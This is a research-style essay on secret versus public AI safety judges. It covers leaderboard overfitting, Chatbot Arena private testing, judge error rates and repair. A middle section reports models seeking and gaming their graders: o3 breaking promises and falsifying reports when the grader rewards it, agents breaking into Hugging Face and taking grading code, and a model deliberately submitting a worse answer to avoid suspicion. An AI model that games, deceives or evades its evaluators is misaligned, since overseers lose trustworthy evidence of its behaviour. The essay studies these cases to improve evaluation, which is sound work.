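The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than it looks. For 400 submissions and 4,000 answers, the formula gives an error bound of about 0.15, roughly twice the 0.07 by which the majority-vote trick inflates an ordinary score. Better evidence for the Ladder comes from a simulation in which Blum and Hardt adapted the trick to work against it. The final score was still no further off than that of the luckiest random guess. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, but that contest had seen little overfitting anyway, perhaps because most contestants only use the leaderboard to check whether their latest idea has helped.

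*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different method for someone who has their own practice data and access to a hidden set. The algorithm compares the person's practice score with the hidden score. If the two are close, it returns the practice score, so the person learns only that it was about right. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score plus random noise and subtracts one unit from a budget, B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The threshold is also noisy, and together the two sources of noise keep any single hidden item from having much influence on the results.

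To answer m questions to within τ, with a chance β of any failure, the hidden set needs roughly

n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

items, up to a constant. The number of questions enters only through logarithms, so someone whose practice scores are honest can check them almost indefinitely. The cost rises with B, the number of times the practice score can turn out to be misleading.

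This would suit a benchmark with practice and official prompts. Suppose a developer's model gives unsafe answers to 3% of the practice prompts and 3.4% of the official ones, and the threshold is one percentage point. The evaluator would report 3%. If the official figure were 6%, the evaluator would report something close to 6%, and the developer would use one unit of its budget.

### When the hidden thing is a judge

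These methods protect a random sample and address the risk that a model does well on the hidden prompts but not on others like them. When the judge is hidden, the risk is that a model satisfies that judge but not careful human raters, which can happen on any prompt.

One part of the theory carries over. Dwork and colleagues show that if someone has received k bits of feedback, there are only 2^k different sets of results they could have seen. Suppose any submission chosen without feedback has at most a chance β of getting a badly misleading score. After k bits, the chance for the next submission is at most

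2^k × β

This holds for any data distribution, so it could also apply to a judge that the evaluator drew at random from many possible judges.

For hidden prompts, β can be very small. With 12,000 independently drawn prompts, the chance that a given model's unsafe rate looks more than three percentage points too low is less than one in two billion. Each five-level grade multiplies the limit on that chance by five, so after ten grades it is still about one in 250.

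A judge's β is much larger, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. If one judge in 100 would seriously overrate a particular model, the limit exceeds 100% after three grades, so it provides no guarantee. Edits that fool most judges without any feedback are an even bigger problem, because they make β large from the start.

A judge's weaknesses are also quicker to learn than a list of answers. To fit a model to 4,000 unrelated hidden answers, a contestant has to extract information about thousands of them. A judge's preference for long responses is a single fact that applies to every response it grades. That is why BITE needed only 25 rounds, while the majority-vote trick needs hundreds of submissions to gain a few points.

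A developer that has found a weakness in a judge can also keep exploiting it on new prompts until the evaluator changes the judge, whereas the contestant's false gain disappears on new questions.

### Private submissions to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows how developers behave when they can test privately and often. Visitors to the website ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. The judges are people, but developers get scores as they would from a secret judge model.

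*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers could choose which model to release and never reveal how the others scored.

Choosing the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if the models are identical. To demonstrate this, researchers submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

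Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still gains from the difference. The disagreement is over the size of the gain. The simulation by Singh and colleagues doesn't settle this, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten models in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena also objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

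A rough calculation gives a figure nearer to Arena's. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. With margins like that, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Increasing Arena data from none to 70% of the mixture raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, though the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result is little evidence about Arena's own scores. But the use of an AI judge makes the result more relevant to secret judges,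 because it suggests that a developer can get better verdicts from an AI judge by training on data from the same source as the test.

Arena still lets developers test several private models. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good way to remove luck, and an evaluator with a secret judge could copy it by retesting the chosen model on new prompts. Retesting wouldn't, however, remove any advantage the developer gained by learning which answers the judge scores highly.

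### What limits on feedback cost honest developers

The most direct protection is to limit the number of tests, but evaluators don't always do this, even when the hidden test set is small. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging (2026)*. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

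A limit has to apply to a whole company, or a developer with 27 models gets 27 times the allowance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard (2015)* finds that even the Ladder needs a hidden set of about M/ε³ items to keep the error below ε when one contestant has M accounts. With ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as much data for the same protection. Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap on private models, such as three at a time per company, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing everything would stop developers from hiding bad results, but it might discourage them from testing early, when problems are easiest to fix.

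A cap on tests makes it hard for a developer to check each new version of its model during training. With only a few tests a year, it could make its model less safe in March and not find out until September. The Ladder has a similar drawback. A developer whose model has got worse sees its previous best score again, so it can't tell a harmful change from one that made no difference.

Limits also matter for developers who don't intend to cheat. *Gaming Without an Attacker (2026)* studies AI systems that search automatically for better programs, and finds that the search can overfit a reused test by itself. A company that connects such a system to a judge could make thousands of submissions before anyone looked at the results.

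Another option is to report only totals, which reduces the information from a test of 12,000 outputs from as much as 12,000 bits to about 14. This makes it much harder to train an imitation of the judge, but is less effective against weaknesses that affect every answer. A developer could make the same stylistic change to all 12,000 outputs and see whether the total moved. At an unsafe rate of around 5%, a change of one percentage point would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Testing each of BITE's eight kinds of edit would take nine runs, including one without edits. Reporting only totals therefore works well if developers get two or three runs, but not if they get fifty.

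Reporting only a total score makes it harder for developers to fix their models, because they can't see which answers failed. Many of the flagged answers may be harmless, as almost half were in the earlier example. A developer that can't tell whether they are might make its model refuse more questions, including harmless ones.

Scores for each hazard category would be more useful to developers, but they would also reveal more about the judge. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback? (2026)* compares a single overall score with separate scores for each task, using an attacker that could make up to 32,768 submissions. On one public leaderboard's data, the attack's 90th-percentile score inflation was 11.9 points with task scores and 3.5 points with overall scores. The attack inflated scores even though the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record, and task scores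 only when no earlier submission had matched or beaten the new one on every task.

Rounding helps only if it is very coarse. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which did not stop the majority-vote trick. Blum and Hardt prove that the trick still works when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, which is about 0.9 percentage points for n = 12,000 outputs. An evaluator would therefore have to round to at least a whole percentage point. A developer that cut its unsafe rate from 1.4% to 0.6% would then see 1% both times. Letter grades are coarser still, but a model close to a boundary can change grade after a very small improvement, so its developer can detect changes much smaller than a full grade.

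Delaying results slows anyone who needs one result before choosing the next submission. At one result a month, BITE's 25 rounds would take about two years. But the majority-vote trick needs only one batch of results, because the contestant can submit all the random guesses together. A developer could also submit many edited versions of its model at once. The evaluator therefore has to limit the size of each batch and ideally use new prompts for each one. Blum and Hardt mention an earlier method that divides the hidden data between rounds, and its error depends on the number of rounds, r, as √(r log k / n).

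Delaying scores does more harm to an honest developer than to one that is gaming the judge, because a company whose current model is giving users dangerous answers needs to know right away, while a company that wants a better grade for its next model can usually wait a month.

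## When the tested model looks for the judge

The tested model can itself be an adversary of a safety judge, because it can reason about how the judge will grade it and adjust its answer to suit. So far, the judge's adversaries have been developers and outside attackers. Cryptography also assumes a human adversary, either a person or an organisation.

Looking for the judge differs from the gaming that training can produce by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model drifted into giving stock opening phrases without needing to know that a judge existed. A model that reasons about its judge can use a new fact about it at once, without further training. Its developer may not know this is happening, in which case a threat such as MLCommons' permanent ban can't deter it.

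OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, after players of tabletop games who choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the request also contained a stray block of text about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. They use the term "reward-seeking" for a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In their paper, a grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, including safety judges and the small programs that check whether code works.

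To please a particular judge, a model needs both the inclination and some information about the judge. Secrecy can only withhold the information.

### Which side o3 took

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to please the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants. They used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

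The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models tend to recognise this as a test. One model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that. So the researchers trained the models further on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that described what the grader and a rival party each preferred, but never how AI models responded. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.

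They trained two copies of each version, with the preferences swapped, and measured the gap

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where G is the grader, D is the rival party, f is some feature of the output, and R is the share of outputs that have it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The rival is there because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users want the same thing, and then it could be trying to serve the users. This happened in the team's early attempts.

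The first features were trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions against all three rivals. When the researchers compared the rivals with each other, the gaps changed much less, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone. But of the four tests that the team used throughout the study, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

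The next feature was honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 trials for each figure:

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
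| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The other copy changed much more, becoming mostly honest after it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This second result is more awkward for an evaluator. If a model behaves well in a test because it expects the judge to reward good behaviour, its grade is poor evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.

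The researchers also tried their method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the first model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second model's gap was 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

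These results call for caution. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions had not had the safety training that developers normally add before release. The tasks were mostly short, simple programming problems. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although a bias in the documents should have affected early and late versions alike, so it can't easily explain the growth. The team also had to adjust its method many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in some other model might only mean that the model had not learned the documents' content.

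These results may not apply to safety judges. The grader in the documents scored code, and the honesty tests counted broken promises and false reports, whereas a safety judge mostly looks for harmful answers. The researchers also gave every model information about its grader, so they did not test how hard it would be for a model to find it on its own.

### Three ways to learn about a judge

**Text in the training data.** Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which can include published rubrics and papers about judges. The o3 experiment is good evidence that text alone can affect a model's behaviour, since the preferences in the documents were fictional but the models still acted on them. Højmark and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a model learned from documents what reward models prefer and then behaved accordingly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025)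 released a replica of a model that exploits reward models' biases and conceals this. Researchers had deliberately trained for that behaviour, so the replica shows what a model can do with such information but not how often ordinary models would do it.

Secrecy helps most with this route, because a model can't have read something that nobody published. An evaluator can't take a rubric back once developers have trained on it. A model that can search the web may also find a rubric published after its training ended.

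However, a real rubric would probably have a much weaker effect than the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues used thousands of documents that all made the same point, and left out the ordinary text that researchers usually mix in. Even so, the models often failed to recall the point while working on some of the tasks. Reading a rubric can also do good, because evaluators want a model to learn a sensible safety policy and follow it everywhere.

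If a developer trains a model with a judge, hiding the judge's rubric and weights makes little difference, because the model learns from the judge's rewards. This is the over-optimisation described earlier. The evaluator can prevent it only by keeping the judge out of training, for example by letting developers train with a different judge.

That would stop a model from learning this judge's quirks through reward, but the model could still learn to look for what graders want. Late versions of o3 responded more than early ones to a grader that existed only in the documents, so the habit they picked up in training carried over to a grader that had never rewarded them.

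An agent that can run programs and work through a task in many steps might look for its judge, but a model that only answers single prompts, as in AILuminate's safety test, cannot. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late versions of o3 searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of runs on some tests. They also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it used its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests.

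Secrecy helps here only if the evaluator can enforce it, and in July 2026 OpenAI could not. Agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to do this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents later retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's systems, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

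METR, an independent evaluation organisation, provided evidence about the agents' motive, but it covered events only up to July 13. The agents took the grading code on July 19, so the evidence about that comes only from OpenAI.

### If secrecy can fail, why not publish?

Secrecy can still be worthwhile after the events of July, even if a capable model will find the judge anyway. Publication gives the information permanently to every developer and every later model. A break-in gives it to some agents, and the owner can respond by shutting them down and replacing what they took.

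The incident also suggests that accurate information would have helped the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of them had read the published paper and code for the test, which described a check on how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's private version did not include that check. Most of the agents already had an answer they had got by cheating, but they believed it would not be enough and kept going. As METR understands it, they could have passed with that answer.

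If OpenAI had published its actual scorer, agents could have gotten passes they hadn't earned, but they would also have had less reason to keep attacking other systems. The secrecy may therefore have protected the score and made the break-in worse. How an evaluator should weigh these effects probably depends on how well it has isolated the agents, because agents that can't reach anything important can do little harm by looking for the scorer.

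These cases are only loosely comparable to safety judging, because the scorer was not a safety judge and OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to see what they could do. The incidents show that secrecy can fail, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary safety test.

They do make a strong case for storing a judge securely. An evaluator that tests agents should keep the judge's weights, prompts and past verdicts on machines that the agents can't reach, and preferably grade after an agent has finished. It should also watch for theft, because it will go on trusting the grades if it doesn't notice a leak. The theft may not show up as high scores. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect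 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What a model can guess

A model that knows nothing about a particular judge may still guess what judges in general reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

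Even if a safety judge is kept secret, a model can easily guess that it will probably like refusals, warnings and a responsible tone. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it can give safe answers until the test ends. The judge is right to pass those answers because they are safe, and careful human raters would pass them too. But a buyer would be wrong to assume that the model will behave the same way in ordinary use. Neither hiding nor publishing the judge helps with this problem, but making test prompts look more like ordinary requests might.

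Guessing works less well for a judge's particular mistakes. The agents in July wrongly expected another AI model to read the records of their work. A model could reasonably guess that a disclaimer makes medical advice look safer, but AILuminate's rule that raters should ignore whether the advice is correct would be much harder to guess. Even sensible guesses can backfire, as when a disclaimer made Claude Haiku 4.5 catch harmful answers it had previously missed. The reply that models can guess is therefore strong where a model only needs to know that judges score safe answers higher, but much weaker where an unsafe answer will pass only if the model knows about a specific flaw.

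Højmark and colleagues' method could help to measure how much a model gains from knowing its judge's rubric, which is still an open question. An evaluator could train one copy of a model on documents about its real judge and another on documents about an invented one, then ask human raters to check the answers the real judge passed. If the judge's false-safe rate was no higher for the first copy, the evaluator would have one less reason to keep the rubric secret.

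## Why openness helps to find and repair a judge's errors

The main reason to publish a judge is to let other people check it. Supporters of openness argue that judges make large errors, that outsiders who can run a judge will find many of them, and that owners are more likely to repair an error once it is public. If they are right, an evaluator that keeps its judge secret will leave more of the judge's errors unrepaired. Hall and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for outside scrutiny in security.

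Each of these claims needs evidence, because outside scrutiny does little to improve a judge that is nearly always right, and an unrepaired error helps only people who want to exploit it.

### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst figures. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their five methods ranged from repeating the plain request to automated searches for text that gets past a model's refusals. Human labellers then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful.

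They ran four public judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. The paper gives both 53% and 57% as the average for all four judges. Moving the thresholds would not have helped much. On one model's answers, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

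These figures understate how accurate the judges would be on everything the models wrote. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over all the answers and had people label only the ones it flagged. As a result, StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the sample, and the sample contains few of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 9,000 are obvious refusals. A judge that gets all of those right, but only 55% of the other 1,000, is 95.5% accurate overall.

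The sample also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed. Of the 6,642 answers it flagged, people rated 1,437 (21.6%) as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so nearly four out of five flags were false alarms. The paper prints 78% next to the harmful count and 22% next to the harmless count, so it appears to have swapped the percentages.

False alarms matter a great deal in jailbreak research because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers to a request. One of the five methods, best-of-n, keeps altering the request slightly and trying again, up to 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, so the attack would count as successful even if every answer were harmless. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons,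 best-of-n had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about the rubric. The labellers assessed whether the model had tried to comply, regardless of whether its instructions would work, and the judges' developers may have used a different criterion.

Commercial models make errors too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose models as judges, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each judge saw two answers and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of the 2,303 pairs that people had also compared.

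In one test the two answers were identical, except that one began with an apology and a statement that it could not respond. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic copy. The share of comparisons that this copy won minus the share it lost was as high as 98%. That figure applies only to otherwise identical answers. When the researchers compared answers from two different models and put the apology in front of all of one model's answers, that model's win rate moved by at most 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models that are about equally safe.

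Not every judge favored answers that contained the apology. Command R penalized them, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Both researchers work for Cohere, which makes these two models. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant wording.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that judges often disagree about the same input. AILuminate has a category for specialised advice, where its judge's error rate could be much higher than a single overall rate would suggest.

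### What outsiders need in order to find errors

The makers of these judges had also tested them. Schwinn and colleagues point out that makers of safety judges generally report very high agreement with human raters, but that the makers' tests leave out the odd text that attacks can produce and the styles of models they didn't try. Outsiders found more errors largely because they tested the judges under different conditions.

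Outside researchers have not always needed a judge's weights to find its errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward apologetic answers by submitting answers and reading the verdicts. An evaluator could therefore let outsiders find many errors by giving them only query access, although a developer could use the same access to learn what passes. Researchers who query a commercial model can also lose access. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study partly because providers often suspend accounts that submit harmful requests.

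Other errors are in the code around the judge. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes an audit of 50 public code repositories for testing and training AI models, in which the maintainers acknowledged seven bugs. The audit also found programs that silently dropped or altered results. In one pattern, a program that failed to read the judge's reply recorded a fixed score, which someone who saw only the final results would take for a real verdict. The auditors could find this fault because they could read the code, and they recorded exactly where in it each finding was so that others could check.

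AI agents now make this kind of checking much less work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated auditor run on 168 benchmarks found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks, including ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. The paper validates these findings against expert reviews and problems that other people had reported independently. The benchmarks were not safety judges, but the result suggests that thoroughly inspecting a public judge no longer takes a large crowd of volunteers. A developer that wants to game the judge can use the same agents, which is the symmetry Anderson described.

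### From a published error to a repaired judge

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted for 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on repair. Its judges decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. In the paper, a false positive is therefore a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The nearest equivalent for a safety judge is a false-safe verdict.

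The researchers used each judge model to find its own weaknesses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. They collected the short strings that the judge model found most probable at the point where an answer should start, then tested which ones it accepted as correct answers. This method requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute if the weights are public.

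The researchers tried six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string from the pool got past the judge on more than 90% of the questions. This is a worst case, because the string replaced the whole answer and any success in the pool counted. When they added strings to the end of a real but wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% for the most vulnerable judge they tested and no more than about 28% for the general-purpose ones.

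They then retrained one of the judges, Qwen3-30B, to reject the strings. To test the repair, they trained a small model on two sets of mathematics problems, with ten runs on each set using the original judge and ten using the repaired one. They put no attack strings into these runs, so the small model had to find any weaknesses itself. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

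| | Original judge | Repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH problems | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K problems | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, MATH (average) | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct, MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. The repaired judge accepted almost none of these either, although the repair had targeted other strings.

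A repair can also make a judge easier to fool. Li and colleagues trained another judge, Omni-Judge, on 50 strings, 41 of which used the same two tricks. Afterwards it accepted fewer than 1% of wrong answers in tests with strings from its own model family, but nearly 100% with strings from other families, up from 30% before the repair. An owner who tested only the known strings would have thought the repair had worked, so outsiders need to test the repaired judge as well. Using ten strings chosen to cover more kinds of trick brought the acceptance rate with other families' strings down to 4%.

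A judge called general-verifier resisted nearly all the strings, but all five training runs that used it still collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, this judge tended to invent one and approve it.

Li and colleagues did not try any of this on safety judges. Retraining a safety judge could be harder, because people can settle whether a mathematics answer is right much more easily than whether a borderline answer is dangerous.

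Knowing about errors can also help an evaluator choose its judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel of three models, picked partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant wording than most single judges, though the apology still affected it. But panels don't help when their members share a weakness. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. An evaluator can't discover such errors by checking whether its judges agree, so it needs human labels.

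Publishing an error does not guarantee that anyone will repair it. Public weights allowed Li and colleagues to retrain copies of judges they did not own, but other people can go on using the faulty originals. Eiras and colleagues showed in 2025 that HarmBench's classifier often missed harmful answers written as stories, yet Schwinn and colleagues still adopted it as one of their four judges a year later. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also warns that one round of human review does not keep a benchmark sound, because tests that reviewers have approved may still reject correct solutions.

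The owner of a secret judge can read all of this research. MLCommons could try every published trick on its ensemble and privately repair what it finds, so secrecy doesn't have to leave in place the errors that many judges share. It does leave the errors peculiar to one judge, which are also the ones it best protects from attackers. It is hard for an evaluator to hide these errors from developers while getting outsiders' help in finding them.

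### Whether the owner will look

If outsiders can't find these errors, the judge's owner has to, and it may have reasons not to look hard. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss companies that run private tests while selling services to the developers they test. Their main example is Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and runs leaderboards with hidden prompts and its own expert raters. Such a company has an incentive to design tests that make its clients' models look good.

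Bansal and Maini argue that the results can be biased even if the company is honest. Its raters may help write a client's training data, and the client's model then learns their preferences. If the same raters later grade the model, they will tend to favor its answers.

They simulated this with two AI models in place of two companies' raters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both evaluators then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new requests:

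| Evaluator | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On a chess-style rating scale, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as evaluator and 81 points behind with Claude. The winner therefore depended on the evaluator. Bansal and Maini also calculate bias scores of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both come from the same difference of 93 comparisons. The experiment can't show which evaluator was more biased, or whether one of them was right. It also measured general quality, not safety.

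One proposal is for evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and to separate the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests, as financial firms separate divisions with conflicting interests. This would be useful, but a buyer who reads the statement learns only that a conflict exists. To find out whether the conflict has affected the grades, somebody has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people or other judges, which is far easier when the judge is public.

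MLCommons is a consortium, but it also has financial ties to developers. Ghosh and colleagues disclose that companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their models included in the first results. Inclusion does not imply a good grade, and MLCommons deserves credit for the disclosure. Ghosh and colleagues also say they welcome constructive criticism of the benchmark, but outside critics never see the judge's verdicts on the official test.

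### Auditing a secret judge in private

An evaluator could address many of these worries by letting an auditor examine the judge in confidence. Auditing a judge means checking both whether it is accurate and whether the evaluator applied it as claimed, and the auditor needs different things for each check.

To check a judge's accuracy, an auditor needs a sample of outputs, the judge's verdicts and human labels. Measuring a false-safe rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 unsafe outputs. If 5% of all outputs are unsafe, people will have to label roughly 7,700 to find that many. The auditor can't save money by labelling only flagged outputs, as Schwinn and colleagues did, because the judge did not flag any of the unsafe outputs it mistook for safe.

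The labels have to be good, too. MLCommons asked a Stanford mental-health group to examine answers about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary labellers may miss problems that a psychiatrist would notice. An evaluator can get this kind of outside help without publishing its judge.

None of this requires access to the weights. Some experimental support comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). In one task, a simulated auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. Giving the auditor more of the classifier's responses cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. Showing it the classifier's internal calculations cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper explains that the difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the classifier's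 outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it. A judge's error rate is also an average over outputs, so the same reasoning should apply.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more than query access. No auditor can try every input, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs might cause failures. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for rare failures that ordinary tests miss. With only query access, auditors also can't test a system's components separately. If AILuminate's ensemble passed an unsafe answer, for instance, the auditor could not tell whether every member had missed it or the combining rule had overruled a member that caught it.

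Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. For a judge, these would include the instructions the labellers received and any weaknesses the evaluator already knew about.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by a professional auditor of algorithms, disagrees. It argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, with an incentive to find problems that are easy to fix. The post also argues that auditors who can only query a system don't have to guess which inputs matter, because a good audit uses all the available records of how the system treated real people.

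That is a good answer for ordinary errors, since an auditor with every past output and verdict could measure a judge's error rates very well. It is much weaker against gaming, because those records contain few of the answers that a developer might later tailor to the judge. To find out how easily someone could fool the judge, an auditor has to try to fool it, and can do so more thoroughly with the weights.

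Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard query access as the minimum for any audit. It requires relatively few resources, the auditor can reuse the same test after the system changes, and the results definitely reflect the system's own behaviour. But query access can't show whether the builders followed good practice, and auditors often need further information.

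They also compare an audit to a court case, in which someone must bear the burden of proof. If everyone presumes a judge is accurate until a critic shows otherwise, secrecy favours the evaluator, because the critic can't collect the evidence. An evaluator that wants to keep its judge secret could reasonably accept the burden itself and show that the judge's error rates are below a stated limit.

Query access is least useful for checking that the evaluator applied the judge as claimed. An evaluator could show the auditor one version of the judge and grade with another, or change a few verdicts afterwards. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related kind of cheating, in which a developer sometimes replaced a classifier's response to one input with its response to another. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no responses, its AUROC for detecting the swaps stayed at about 0.5, however many queries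 it made. With access to all the internal layers, the average rose to roughly 0.7. These were tiny classifiers with five input features, so we can infer little about language models from the exact figures. An auditor with a copy of the judge and the official test's outputs can check more simply, by running the judge again and comparing the verdicts.

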